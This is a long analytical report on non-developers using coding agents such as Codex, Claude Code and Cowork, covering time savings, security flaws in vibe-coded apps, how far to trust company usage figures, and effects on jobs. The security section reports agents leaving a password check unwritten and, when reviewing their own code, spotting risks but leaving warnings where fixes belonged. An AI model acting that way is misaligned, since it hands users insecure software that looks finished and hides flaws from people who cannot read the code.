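But nobody timed the users. Jeremy Yang's blog post, also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, explains that the team assumed how long a person would need for each step that Search left undone, and allowed ten minutes for supervising Computer. The 36 minutes therefore seem to be the 26 minutes of machine work plus those ten. A language model's estimates gave similar savings, and 25 users the team interviewed reported larger ones.

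On these assumptions, supervision would have to take about four hours to cancel out the time saved, so careful checking alone probably wouldn't do so. But the estimate doesn't include the consequences of errors the user misses. If a manager spends ten minutes looking over a table and doesn't notice that orders are missing, the estimated saving is the same as if the table were correct.

The study's evidence on quality has the same weakness. Users expressed dissatisfaction in their next message 55% less often with Computer than with Search, but this measure leaves out mistakes they hadn't noticed.

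About 23% of requests to Perplexity's agent, Computer, involved a kind of activity that the user hadn't attempted with Search. Yang argues that agents encourage people to attempt tasks that take a lot of work to do but whose results are relatively easy to check. That is plausible for a web page, which anyone can click through, but less so for a sales forecast, especially if the user is working outside their own field.

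### What non-programmers build and what they miss

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman who studied educational management in Bucharest and had no software development experience. She wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google AI Studio build it, tested it and got the bugs fixed. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with an app for a real problem at her workplace. The specification, the AI's replies and the app were all in Romanian. A single success shows that this is possible, but not how many people try it and give up.

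*FlowCheck* (2026) tested three AI systems by having each build four apps, including an online shop and an image gallery, and then change them in three further steps. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

The researchers found these failures because they listed what each app should do before the AI built it, then checked the app against the list. Someone without a list would find only the bugs they happened to run into. A non-programmer can write a list too, and for the sales table it might contain a single line: "The total should match the accounts."

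Errors that produce a message are probably less of an obstacle than they used to be. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier study of livestreamed coding in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages into the AI one after another. Codex can act on such messages by itself, but this doesn't help with errors that produce no message.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally between non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups saw AI-generated code as useful but often fragile. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it before using it. Non-developers were the only group in which some people said they never did. This group was also the most likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

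Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable. About 65% of the non-developers used vibe coding for hobbies and 28% for work, and a broken game does little harm. The results suggest that people can learn to check. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the three labels no longer predicted who checked. People who coded more without AI checked more often. Most participants used ChatGPT, so people who use full agents may have different habits.

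### Security flaws in published apps

A flaw in an app on the public internet can expose the data of everyone who uses it, while an error in a private spreadsheet mostly affects the people who rely on it. In 2025 an official vulnerability record described such a flaw in websites made with Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. The sites' databases did not adequately restrict which data each visitor could read, so strangers could read users' data without logging in. The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

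Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a similar case themselves in a healthcare provider's platform, which exposed a large amount of customer information. They collected 9,041 open-source apps in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited a random 200 of the web apps that were online. They searched for flaws with AI tools, and two of the researchers then confirmed each one by hand.

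Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 flaws as high or critical in severity. In 64% of the apps, people could see or do things they shouldn't have been able to.

More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the user's request didn't mention, such as checking what people type into a form before the app uses it. In another case, the agent put off writing the password check and never did it. The login page would have worked in a quick test by its maker, but anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that person.

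Deng and colleagues don't separate apps by their makers' training, and some makers were surely developers, so the 91% is not a failure rate for non-programmers. They also didn't audit a comparable set of apps written by people.

In a rough comparison by Baumann and colleagues, vibe coding introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when they shared the work with an agent. All of these users were developers, so a lack of training can't explain much of the gap, though differences between the projects might.

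Much of what knowledge workers make with Codex carries less of this risk. A slide deck has no login page, and at launch only colleagues could open pages made with Sites. Permission limits also help, because an agent with read-only access to customer records can't delete them.

Approval requests are a weaker protection because people can only make sensible decisions about actions they understand. Perplexity's Computer asked for approval in 24% of sessions. None of these controls would have found the sales manager's missing orders.

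### Can a better request or an automatic review fix this?

Deng and colleagues tested some remedies by recreating the conditions in which AI had introduced 70 of the flaws. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models the same tasks, changed one thing at a time and counted how often the flaw came back in 210 attempts:

| What the team changed | Attempts in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a short request in non-expert language) | 26% |
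| Asked for code that was "ready for production" | 11% |
| Added a skill with security instructions | 12% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Used a stronger model | 26% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 46% |

The most effective change was a short phrase that anyone can add to a prompt. A company could also install a security skill for all its staff, who wouldn't need to know what was in it. Detailed technical instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them too literally and used less of its own judgment. Someone who copies a detailed technical prompt from the internet may therefore get a less secure app than someone who asks plainly.

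Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped. In about a fifth of the attempts that reproduced a flaw, the agent had identified the risk but went ahead, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Someone who never opens the code won't see a comment that a programmer might act on.

A separate automatic review looks more promising. The AI tools in Deng and colleagues' audit needed less than 40 minutes of computing time per app, and when outside security researchers examined 20 apps without seeing the results, they found nothing that the process had missed. But the tools also raised many false alarms. The team confirmed 56% of the 2,125 possible flaws that remained after it merged duplicates. A non-programmer would struggle to tell which ones mattered, so a company would still need someone with security training to review the results. Some services try to avoid this step.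 According to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Lovable has a security scan that can fix the problems it finds.

### Who looks after the tool later?

Even a correct program needs upkeep. It may rely on outside code that needs security updates, and it may stop working when another system changes the format of its data. Deng and colleagues traced 72 flaws (6%) to upkeep that the agent had left to the user. In one case, an app saved backups of its database, and the user unknowingly published them. The backups contained people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

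Many of these apps probably get little attention after the initial work. In the full collection of 9,041, the median time between the first and last recorded change was just over eight days. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because some of the apps may have been finished and others brand new.

The problem gets harder when the maker changes jobs. None of these studies followed a tool after its maker left, so there is no data on who takes it over. If the sales manager leaves, a colleague or the IT department could take over the tool, or it could be left with nobody to maintain it.

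Agents could make such a handover easier than it was with a complicated old spreadsheet. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request in the SWE-chat data, at 18% of prompts. A new manager could ask Codex to explain the sales program in plain language. The explanation could show that the program leaves out three customers, but unless her predecessor wrote down the reason, she would still have to find out whether he left them out on purpose.

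## Do sources outside OpenAI show the same shift?

Data from other sources also show coding agents spreading beyond software, but they don't confirm that about 20% of Codex users are non-developers or that this group is growing three times as fast as developers. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which, like OpenAI, sells coding agents and has reason to advertise their spread. Most of the other measures count companies or code projects, so they don't show whether a user is an accountant or a programmer.

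### How far to trust OpenAI's own numbers

OpenAI counted the users, sorted them into developers and others, and chose which results to publish. The Next Web objected that no third party had verified the figures. It thought the June paper was most useful as a sign of where OpenAI wanted investors to believe the market was heading before a possible IPO later in the year. Constellation Research thought OpenAI had issued its 2 June report to win attention back from Anthropic, and expected more "dueling headlines" as both companies prepared to go public.

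OpenAI has since put off its listing. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". But that was in September, three months after the figures came out, and OpenAI wants to sell Codex whether or not it goes public.

The paper isn't independent either. Two of its three university authors were paid contractors, and Johnston and colleagues list Sarah Friar, who became OpenAI's chief financial officer in 2024, among the people who reviewed it. Most companies would check a paper based on confidential customer data, but outsiders can't tell whether the review changed anything.

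In the paper's favor, it includes information that does not help sell Codex and that OpenAI could have left out if its only aim had been to impress investors. Adoption on personal plans was below 1%, the median user outside OpenAI ran Codex only intermittently during the day, and the team warns that OpenAI's workforce is not representative of other organizations.

The team also published its classifiers' labels and its sample sizes. It measured the mix of tasks in 4% of users and gave error bars for the results. These error bars show how much the results might change with a different random sample. They don't account for classifier mistakes, which would recur in every sample.

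Outsiders can compare OpenAI's documents with one another, which reveals the gap between 20% and 30–38%. They could also apply the published labels to conversations they already have, such as the public SWE-chat sessions. The people in those sessions are developers, so if many were labeled knowledge workers, the labels may be unreliable. But only OpenAI can check the total number of users, the share with each persona in a given week, or the two growth rates behind "three times".

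### Who uses Claude Code?

Anthropic sells two agents that compete with Codex. It released Claude Code, mainly for programmers, in February 2025 and Cowork, for office work, in January 2026. Axios says they were the first agents to attract non-coders at scale, but it gives no numbers.

The study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions described earlier is the closest match to OpenAI's data because it also covers who the users are. But Anthropic classified users by inferred occupation, so it would count a lawyer who mostly writes scripts as a legal worker, not a developer.

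In Anthropic's report, people in computing and mathematical jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, arts, design and media, management, and science, in that order. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were management, sales and legal occupations. The report doesn't give their growth rates or show whether they grew faster than software jobs, so readers can't use it to check OpenAI's threefold claim.

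OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* also lists sales and legal among the fastest-growing functions for Codex. The two companies identified these groups differently, so a quirk in one company's classifier is unlikely to explain the match. However, both groups probably started small.

Programmers may be more common in the 30% of sessions without an inferred occupation than in the rest. Anthropic told its classifier not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, and to leave a session unclassified if there were no other clues. A folder of contracts suggests that the user is a lawyer, but an ordinary web project gives no such clue about the user's job.

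That could distort the mix a good deal. For example, programmers might run 70 of 100 sessions and other people the remaining 30. If the classifier classifies 43 of the programmers' sessions and 27 of the others, people outside software account for 39% of the 70 classified sessions, though their true share is 30%.

The kind of work done in Claude Code also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% of sessions to about 20%, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. OpenAI reports a shift in the same direction for Codex. But programmers also write documents and analyse data, so the change could have happened without any new users from outside software.

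### What people do with Cowork

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May, about the time OpenAI was preparing its figures. Business processes and operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or combining updates into one report, made up 33.4% of sessions, and content creation and copywriting another 16.4%. Software development accounted for 8.7%, and DevOps and infrastructure for 7%, so about 84% of sessions were for something else.

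Anthropic labelled the work in each session, not the person's job, so the 84% figure doesn't mean that 84% of Cowork users are non-developers. Anthropic suggests that programmers write their code in Claude Code and use Cowork for things like status reports. The sample came from more than 600,000 organizations. Each supplied at least one session, so at least half of the sample must have come from different organizations, and a few heavy users can't account for most of it.

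Codex combines uses that Anthropic splits between Claude Code and Cowork, so a fair comparison would pool those two products. But their samples can't simply be added together, because Anthropic capped the number of Cowork sessions it sampled per hour. The Cowork sample therefore shows how usage divides among different kinds of work, but not how much usage there is or how quickly it is growing.

Anthropic also disclosed that the shares shifted around 11 May, apparently because its labelling system changed, so it used only data from after the change. If OpenAI changed its own classifier without adjusting for it, its count of knowledge workers could also jump even if people's requests stayed the same.

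Cowork does seem to have spread quickly. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that early adoption of Cowork had outpaced that of Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026). But Cowork had a much easier start, because Anthropic probably had far more customers to offer it to. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier (IT之家, *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*, 2026).

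Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is somewhat stronger evidence than a blog post, because a company can face legal claims over false statements in such a filing. But it is still the company's own account, and according to its cover, no regulator has judged its accuracy.

### Asking people what they do

In a survey, researchers can ask people their jobs instead of guessing from their files or requests. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to records of how they used the product. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of employed Americans.

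The survey doesn't measure how many people outside software use agents, because people who only chat with Claude could also take part. Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population. The company invited a random sample of its own users, some of whom didn't answer, and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied.

The survey shows how much results can depend on whether jobs or activities are counted. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to managers using Claude for things other than managing. A classifier that identified managers by their requests would miss most of them, much as OpenAI's can miss a product manager who spends the month building dashboards.

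A representative survey would have to sample workers in general instead of one company's customers. It would also have to separate agents from chatbots, for example by asking respondents whether an AI system had changed files or operated other software for them in the past week. Asking only about "AI" would count someone who has Codex rebuild the monthly accounts the same as someone who asks ChatGPT for a synonym. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Bick, Blandin and Deming on how quickly workers have adopted AI, but it covers generative AI as a whole.

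Figures by job are easier to collect at a single company. gu-log's *Ramp's PMs Are Sending Their Own PRs Now* (2026) reports figures that Ian Macomber, head of data at the finance software company Ramp, posted in February. According to Macomber, 80% of Ramp's product managers, 70% of its compliance staff and 55% of its finance staff had adopted Claude Code within six weeks.

These figures are useful because they break down adoption by job and come from a customer of the agent's maker. They also date from several months before OpenAI's announcement. But they are secondhand, "adopted" could mean that someone tried the agent once, and Ramp is a technology company whose staff may be unusually keen. Its high adoption rates make it look more like OpenAI itself than like a typical business customer.

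### Following the money

Ramp also publishes an index of AI spending, based on what its customers pay for. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports the April results, which cover more than 50,000 American businesses. About 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, and 50.6% paid for some kind of AI.

The share of businesses paying OpenAI fell that month, even though the number of Codex users was rising quickly. Both can be true because the new users could have been on free or personal plans, outside the United States, or at companies that already paid OpenAI. A company that adds 50 accountants to its existing contract still counts as one paying business.

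Spending per employee is a little more informative. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median company spends $11.38 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend $7,450. At the median rate, a company of 100 people would spend $1,138 a month, which could pay for about 57 subscriptions at $20 each or for one programmer with a large usage bill. The average per employee would be the same in both cases.

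Large AI bills probably reflect programmers' use more than office workers'. TechInformed reports Ramp's finding that companies that adopted AI were already more engineering-intensive than the rest. Rijo reports that people who don't code cost an average of less than $75 a month on Anthropic's Enterprise plans. According to IT之家, among Enterprise customers using Claude Code, the top 5% by spending pay about 20 times as much as ordinary customers without it.

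IT之家's wording leaves it unclear whether a "customer" is a company or a single user. If it is a single user, 20 typical office workers would add only as much to a company's bill as one heavy user of Claude Code. A large increase in non-developer users could then be hard to see in spending data.

### Why public code misses the spreadsheet

Without a company's help, researchers usually measure the use of coding agents by searching public code repositories. A repository is a project's folder with a record of every change, and programmers often publish theirs on GitHub. Some agents leave traces there, such as a tag naming the agent as co-author of a change or a file of its settings.

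Anthropic cites a study that searched 128,000 public repositories and found traces of coding agents in an estimated 16% to 23% of projects by the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created after that. This is good evidence that programmers were taking up agents quickly. The figures probably understate the increase, because people can remove the tags or never add them.

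The office manager with the dental supply orders would not show up in these studies. She never creates a repository, so there is nowhere to put a co-author tag. Even if she asked for a small ordering tool, researchers couldn't see it if she kept it on the company's network.

If she did publish the tool on GitHub, her account would show a username but not necessarily a job, so the project would look much like a programmer's. Non-developers could go from a tenth of an agent's users to half without visibly changing the repository figures. The method also misses private company code, which includes a lot of work by professional programmers.

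App-building services such as Replit, Lovable and Base44 reach some of the people whom repository studies miss. *Code for All* (2026), a paper about teaching through vibe coding, describes these services as the most hands-off way to make software. Users typically wait 20 minutes or more for an app. They often can't see or change the code, and to edit it by hand, they first have to export it to a programmer's editor.

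People with no programming experience are an obvious market for app builders, but a count of accounts wouldn't show how many users fit that description, because programmers might also use app builders to try out an idea quickly. The counts would also leave out most of the documents, slides and spreadsheets that Codex's knowledge workers ask for, since someone who wants a quarterly report has little reason to open an app builder.

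### A quarter of requests in India

The figure that more than a quarter of Codex requests in India were not about coding also comes from OpenAI, so it isn't independent support for the 20%. According to The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI gave the figure at Mumbai Tech Week on 28 May, and the requests included drafting documents, pulling information together, automating research and organizing communication.

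The figure also measures something different from the 20%. In a share of requests, someone who sends 30 counts three times as much as someone who sends 10. These three invented groups of 100 users all produce the same share of non-coding requests:

| Developers | Non-developers | Non-coding share of requests | Non-developer share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, each sending 15 coding requests and 5 others | None | 25% | 0% |
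| 75 people, each sending 20 coding requests | 25 people, each sending 20 other requests | 25% | 25% |
| 50 people, each sending 30 coding requests | 50 people, each sending 10 other requests | 25% | 50% |

The third group is plausible if office workers use Codex for occasional jobs while programmers use it all day. The first is plausible too, since developers also write memos and summarize meetings. The India figure alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

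The Indian Express described a shift in how people in India use Codex, but it gave no earlier share for comparison, so its report can't show a trend. India may also have an unusually large base of programmers, since OpenAI reported in February that use of Codex for coding there was about three times the global average. If so, the non-coding share could be higher in other countries.

### Comparing the sources

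Anthropic's study of Claude Code and the figures from Ramp's own staff are the best outside evidence that people in other occupations have taken up coding agents. Neither gives the share of an agent's weekly users who work outside software, which is needed to check OpenAI's 20%.

| Source | Population and date | How it identifies non-developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 June report | Weekly Codex users, early June 2026 | Most frequent kind of request (probably) | About 20% knowledge workers |
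| Johnston and colleagues | Codex users outside OpenAI, to 11 June 2026 | Most frequent kind of request | About 30% non-developers on business and enterprise plans, 38% on personal plans |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | About 400,000 sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | Occupation inferred from the session | Computing jobs the largest group; management, sales and legal the fastest-growing others |
| Anthropic, Cowork | 1.2 million sessions, May 2026 | It doesn't; it labels the work | About 84% of sessions outside software development and DevOps |
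| Anthropic, survey | About 9,700 Claude users, with usage from May and June 2026 | Occupation given by the user | About 70% outside computing jobs, including people who only chat |
| gu-log | Ramp's staff, February 2026 | Job or department | 80% of product managers, 70% of compliance staff and 55% of finance staff had adopted Claude Code |
| VentureBeat | More than 50,000 US businesses, April 2026 | It doesn't; it counts companies | 34.4% paid Anthropic, 32.3% paid OpenAI |
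| Repository study cited by Anthropic | 128,000 public repositories, October 2025 | It doesn't; it counts projects | Signs of agents in 16% to 23% |
| The Indian Express | Codex requests from India, May 2026 | It doesn't; OpenAI labelled requests | More than a quarter not about coding |

The Cowork figures will be hard to update because Anthropic merged Cowork with ordinary chat, for Pro and Max subscribers in September and for Enterprise customers in October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). A later sample could include many people who would previously have used only chat, so the mix of work could change even if everyone kept asking for the same things.

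## What does it change about who does which work?

Staff in OpenAI's business departments now do a fair amount of technical work with Codex. It is much less clear whether this relieves engineers of small jobs or reduces the need for engineers. Research on AI and employment tracks occupations, firms or programmers, and none of the studies below records whether office workers have started building what developers used to build.

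### Coding by people in business jobs

OpenAI reported in its 25 June post that over a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Its examples of technical work by non-technical staff include automating a process, converting data, building tools and debugging.

OpenAI's chart sorts staff into five groups. In data science and research, engineering and coding was the largest category of Codex work. Knowledge work was the largest in finance and business operations, in product, marketing and operations, and among other staff. Virtualization Review noted that these groups also did substantial data and financial analysis. OpenAI's written account gives only a combined coding share for business functions.

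The coding figure is a share of output tokens, and programs are long. If thirty memos take 1,000 tokens each and one small tool takes 10,000, coding makes up a quarter of the tokens but only one request in 31. Coding may therefore be a much smaller share of business staff's requests than of their output tokens.

OpenAI gave no earlier share for comparison, and finance teams were writing spreadsheet macros long before Codex. It also didn't report whether engineers would otherwise have done the work. If a marketer automates a chore that no engineer would have had time for, the engineers' workload doesn't change.

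Non-technical staff are generating more with AI. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median output across ChatGPT and Codex rose 32-fold in customer support, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. These figures cover all text, not just code.

OpenAI is also an unusual workplace. Besides the cheap access and encouragement mentioned earlier, its staff know the latest models well, and many of their tasks are closely related to the systems the company is developing, as Johnston and colleagues point out. A recruiter there whose script breaks can probably find someone nearby to fix it, which is not true at most firms.

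### Two readings of one dashboard

In OpenAI's optimistic reading, the product manager who builds her own dashboard no longer has to wait for the software team, and the developers can spend their time on harder problems. She also doesn't have to explain to someone else what she wants. That may matter a good deal, since Johnston and colleagues cite theoretical work in which AI brings the largest gains when it can carry out several steps in a row.

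In the pessimistic reading, the company needs fewer of the developers and analysts who used to build dashboards. The product manager also takes over the testing and upkeep without training in either, so she might miss security flaws like those described earlier.

Whether specialists move to harder work or companies employ fewer of them depends on how much other work is waiting. For example, if a data team of five handles 500 requests a year and colleagues start doing 200 of those themselves, the team has two people's time to spare. The company will use that time for difficult projects if it has a backlog of them. Otherwise, it may not replace the next two analysts who leave.

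The small jobs may also come back to the engineers half-finished. Scientific American reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found engineers helping co-workers who had vibe-coded incomplete software. Repairing a tool may or may not take an engineer less time than building it.

### How much of the extra code becomes finished software?

The optimistic reading assumes that more code means more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this for professional software by combining the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used.

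The team matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed. It chose developers from a year earlier because many who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The study wasn't randomized, so a rise in activity might reflect people adopting a tool as they start a busy project. The team tried to rule this out by matching on 12 weeks of earlier activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI, among other checks.

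The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. For developers who used all three, the cumulative effects were:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
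| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still need a person, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. At very high values, extra code could make up for a shortage of reviewers.

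A simplified version shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, the standard formula gives output as (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The team also looked at four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them.

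The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, such as the product manager's dashboard. She is the dashboard's user, so it doesn't need to attract others, and she can start using it without a pull request or a release. More of her extra code may therefore end up in use than a professional's does. But she also skips the review, when a second person might have noticed a mistake. Skipping it partly explains both the speed in the optimistic reading and the risk in the pessimistic one.

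If non-developers use coding agents to contribute to shared software, developers have to review that code, which could add to their work. According to GitHub, an AI agent is now involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier (UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*, a summary of a CNBC report).

### Time saved without a change in tasks

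The best-designed study here of office workers tested an AI assistant, not an agent. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms for six months. The researchers randomly chose which workers got an AI tool built into the email, meeting and writing programs they already used.

In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of those workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. But the researchers detected no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did.

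This counts against the idea that people drift into other roles as soon as AI saves them time. It is weaker evidence about Codex, since a tool that drafts emails doesn't give a marketer a new way to build a dashboard. The firms also gave the tool to individuals whose colleagues often didn't have it, so teams had little reason to reassign work. OpenAI, by contrast, moved the whole company to Codex and held training sessions. Both results make sense if roles change only when a team reorganizes around agents.

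### What job postings show

If AI were replacing analysts or junior developers, employers should be advertising for fewer of them. Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, found that demand and skill requirements fell in jobs made up of structured mental tasks and rose in jobs where people work with AI.

*Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Chinese university SUFE, describes a study of nearly all US job postings from 2019 to March 2025. The researchers used ChatGPT to rate how far generative AI could automate each of more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. After ChatGPT's release, postings fell by 13% in the occupations most open to automation and rose by 20% in those that mix automatable tasks with ones that need a person. Postings for the most automatable occupations also listed 7% fewer skills.

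Financial analysts are in the second group, which mildly supports the optimistic reading. But the data end a month before OpenAI released Codex, so they cover only the period when people had chatbots and early coding tools. Even if chatbots made an analyst's judgment more valuable, that analyst could still lose work to a colleague who uses an agent.

Later studies disagree about whether there is an effect. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that generative AI had no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations, even though the average American worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to it within two years. But Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, concluded from millions of postings that generative AI is changing demand for labor in Texas.

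Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked within firms instead, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply relative to other firms. This is compatible with Hartley and colleagues' null result, because a firm that hires a senior analyst instead of a junior one leaves the occupation's total unchanged.

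### Are companies hiring fewer developers?

Employers are advertising for more developers than in early 2025, but far fewer than at the 2022 peak. Indeed's index of US software development postings, which is set to 100 in February 2020, reached 78.1 in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). That is up from 61.1 in May 2025, but down from a peak of 233.8 in 2022 and about 22% below the level before the pandemic.

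Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, dates the recovery in developer job postings from the launch of Claude Code in February 2025. Between then and mid-2026, developer postings rose by almost 15%, while postings overall fell by 7%. The lab acknowledges that this could be a coincidence. At least, the spread of coding agents hasn't stopped employers from looking for more developers.

The lab also describes the recovery as concentrated in senior roles, which accounted for 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026. However, senior roles made up 69.3% of all software development postings in early 2026, according to a July post by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If both posts define "senior" the same way, postings for less experienced developers grew nearly as fast as senior postings.

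Employment figures are better evidence of trouble for beginners. Stanford research cited by International Business Times found that the number of employed developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since 2024. The unemployment rate for recent graduates in general has also risen, by 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

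US government forecasters expect the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, from about 1.72 million to 1.89 million. They expect a 7% decline in computer programmers, whom they count separately as people who write code to someone else's specification. An engineer who builds a dashboard that a product manager has described is doing this kind of programming, so the forecast fits the idea that routine building is the work most at risk.

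Demand at technology companies looks different again. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) used US hiring records and job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. In November he reported that product managers were doing well, demand for engineers had stalled and demand for designers was at a record low. Product managers and designers can both use agents to build things they once had to request, so this ability alone can't explain why product managers are in demand and designers are not.

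None of these figures isolates the effect of non-developers using agents. Brookings explains that researchers usually combine employment data with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI or use of it. Such data would not show whether fewer postings for data analysts meant that analysts were getting more done with AI, that their colleagues were now doing the analysis, or that companies had hired too many people after the pandemic.

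### Supervising several agents at once

Some heavy users find managing agents stressful, though their accounts sound more like compulsion than fatigue. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios that ordinary hard work is like running a marathon and managing agents is like watching a gripping television series: "One tires you out and the other keeps you up all night." Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, described spending months in a "state of AI psychosis" as he tried to find out what agents could do.

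Both men are technical experts, and neither account shows how common the problem is. Johnston and colleagues measured how many agents people ran at once, but not how they felt about it. Outside OpenAI, about a third of users ran tasks in parallel, and most of them never ran more than two at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more at some point. The 1% of its staff who used agents most had them working for about 71 hours a day in total, or roughly three agents around the clock.

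Nobody can watch all of that, so the strain probably depends on how much checking each task needs. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, had Claude Code update his five-year-old paper on voting by mail. He then hired a graduate student to audit the update, and the student found missing data and coding errors. Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision from someone with PhD-level knowledge. A person running five such projects at once would have to check all five papers or trust some without reading them.

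In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, by contrast, participants did less work outside regular hours. An assistant that shortens the email queue seems to free up people's evenings. The experiment didn't test whether an agent that can always take on another task does the same.

### What OpenAI wants governments to do

OpenAI ended its June report with four proposals. Public agencies should use agents to cut backlogs, and judge them by results such as shorter waits and fewer forms. Governments should fund practical AI training and encourage employers to give people paid time for it. They should support adoption led by workers, with grants and formal channels for staff and managers to shape how their workplace uses AI. Agencies should be able to buy AI tools to solve particular problems, with privacy, security and human oversight as conditions of any pilot.

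The training proposal fits the optimistic reading, in which people keep their jobs and learn to do more in them. Suraj Srinivasan, who co-wrote the job-posting study, gave companies somewhat different advice in the Harvard article, which came out before OpenAI's report. He also recommends training in AI, but warns that workers whose jobs are open to automation may lose them unless they develop skills such as judgment and communication.

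None of the four proposals provides for people who lose their jobs. OpenAI wants human oversight in public-sector pilots, but it doesn't say who should check and maintain the small tools that office workers build for themselves.
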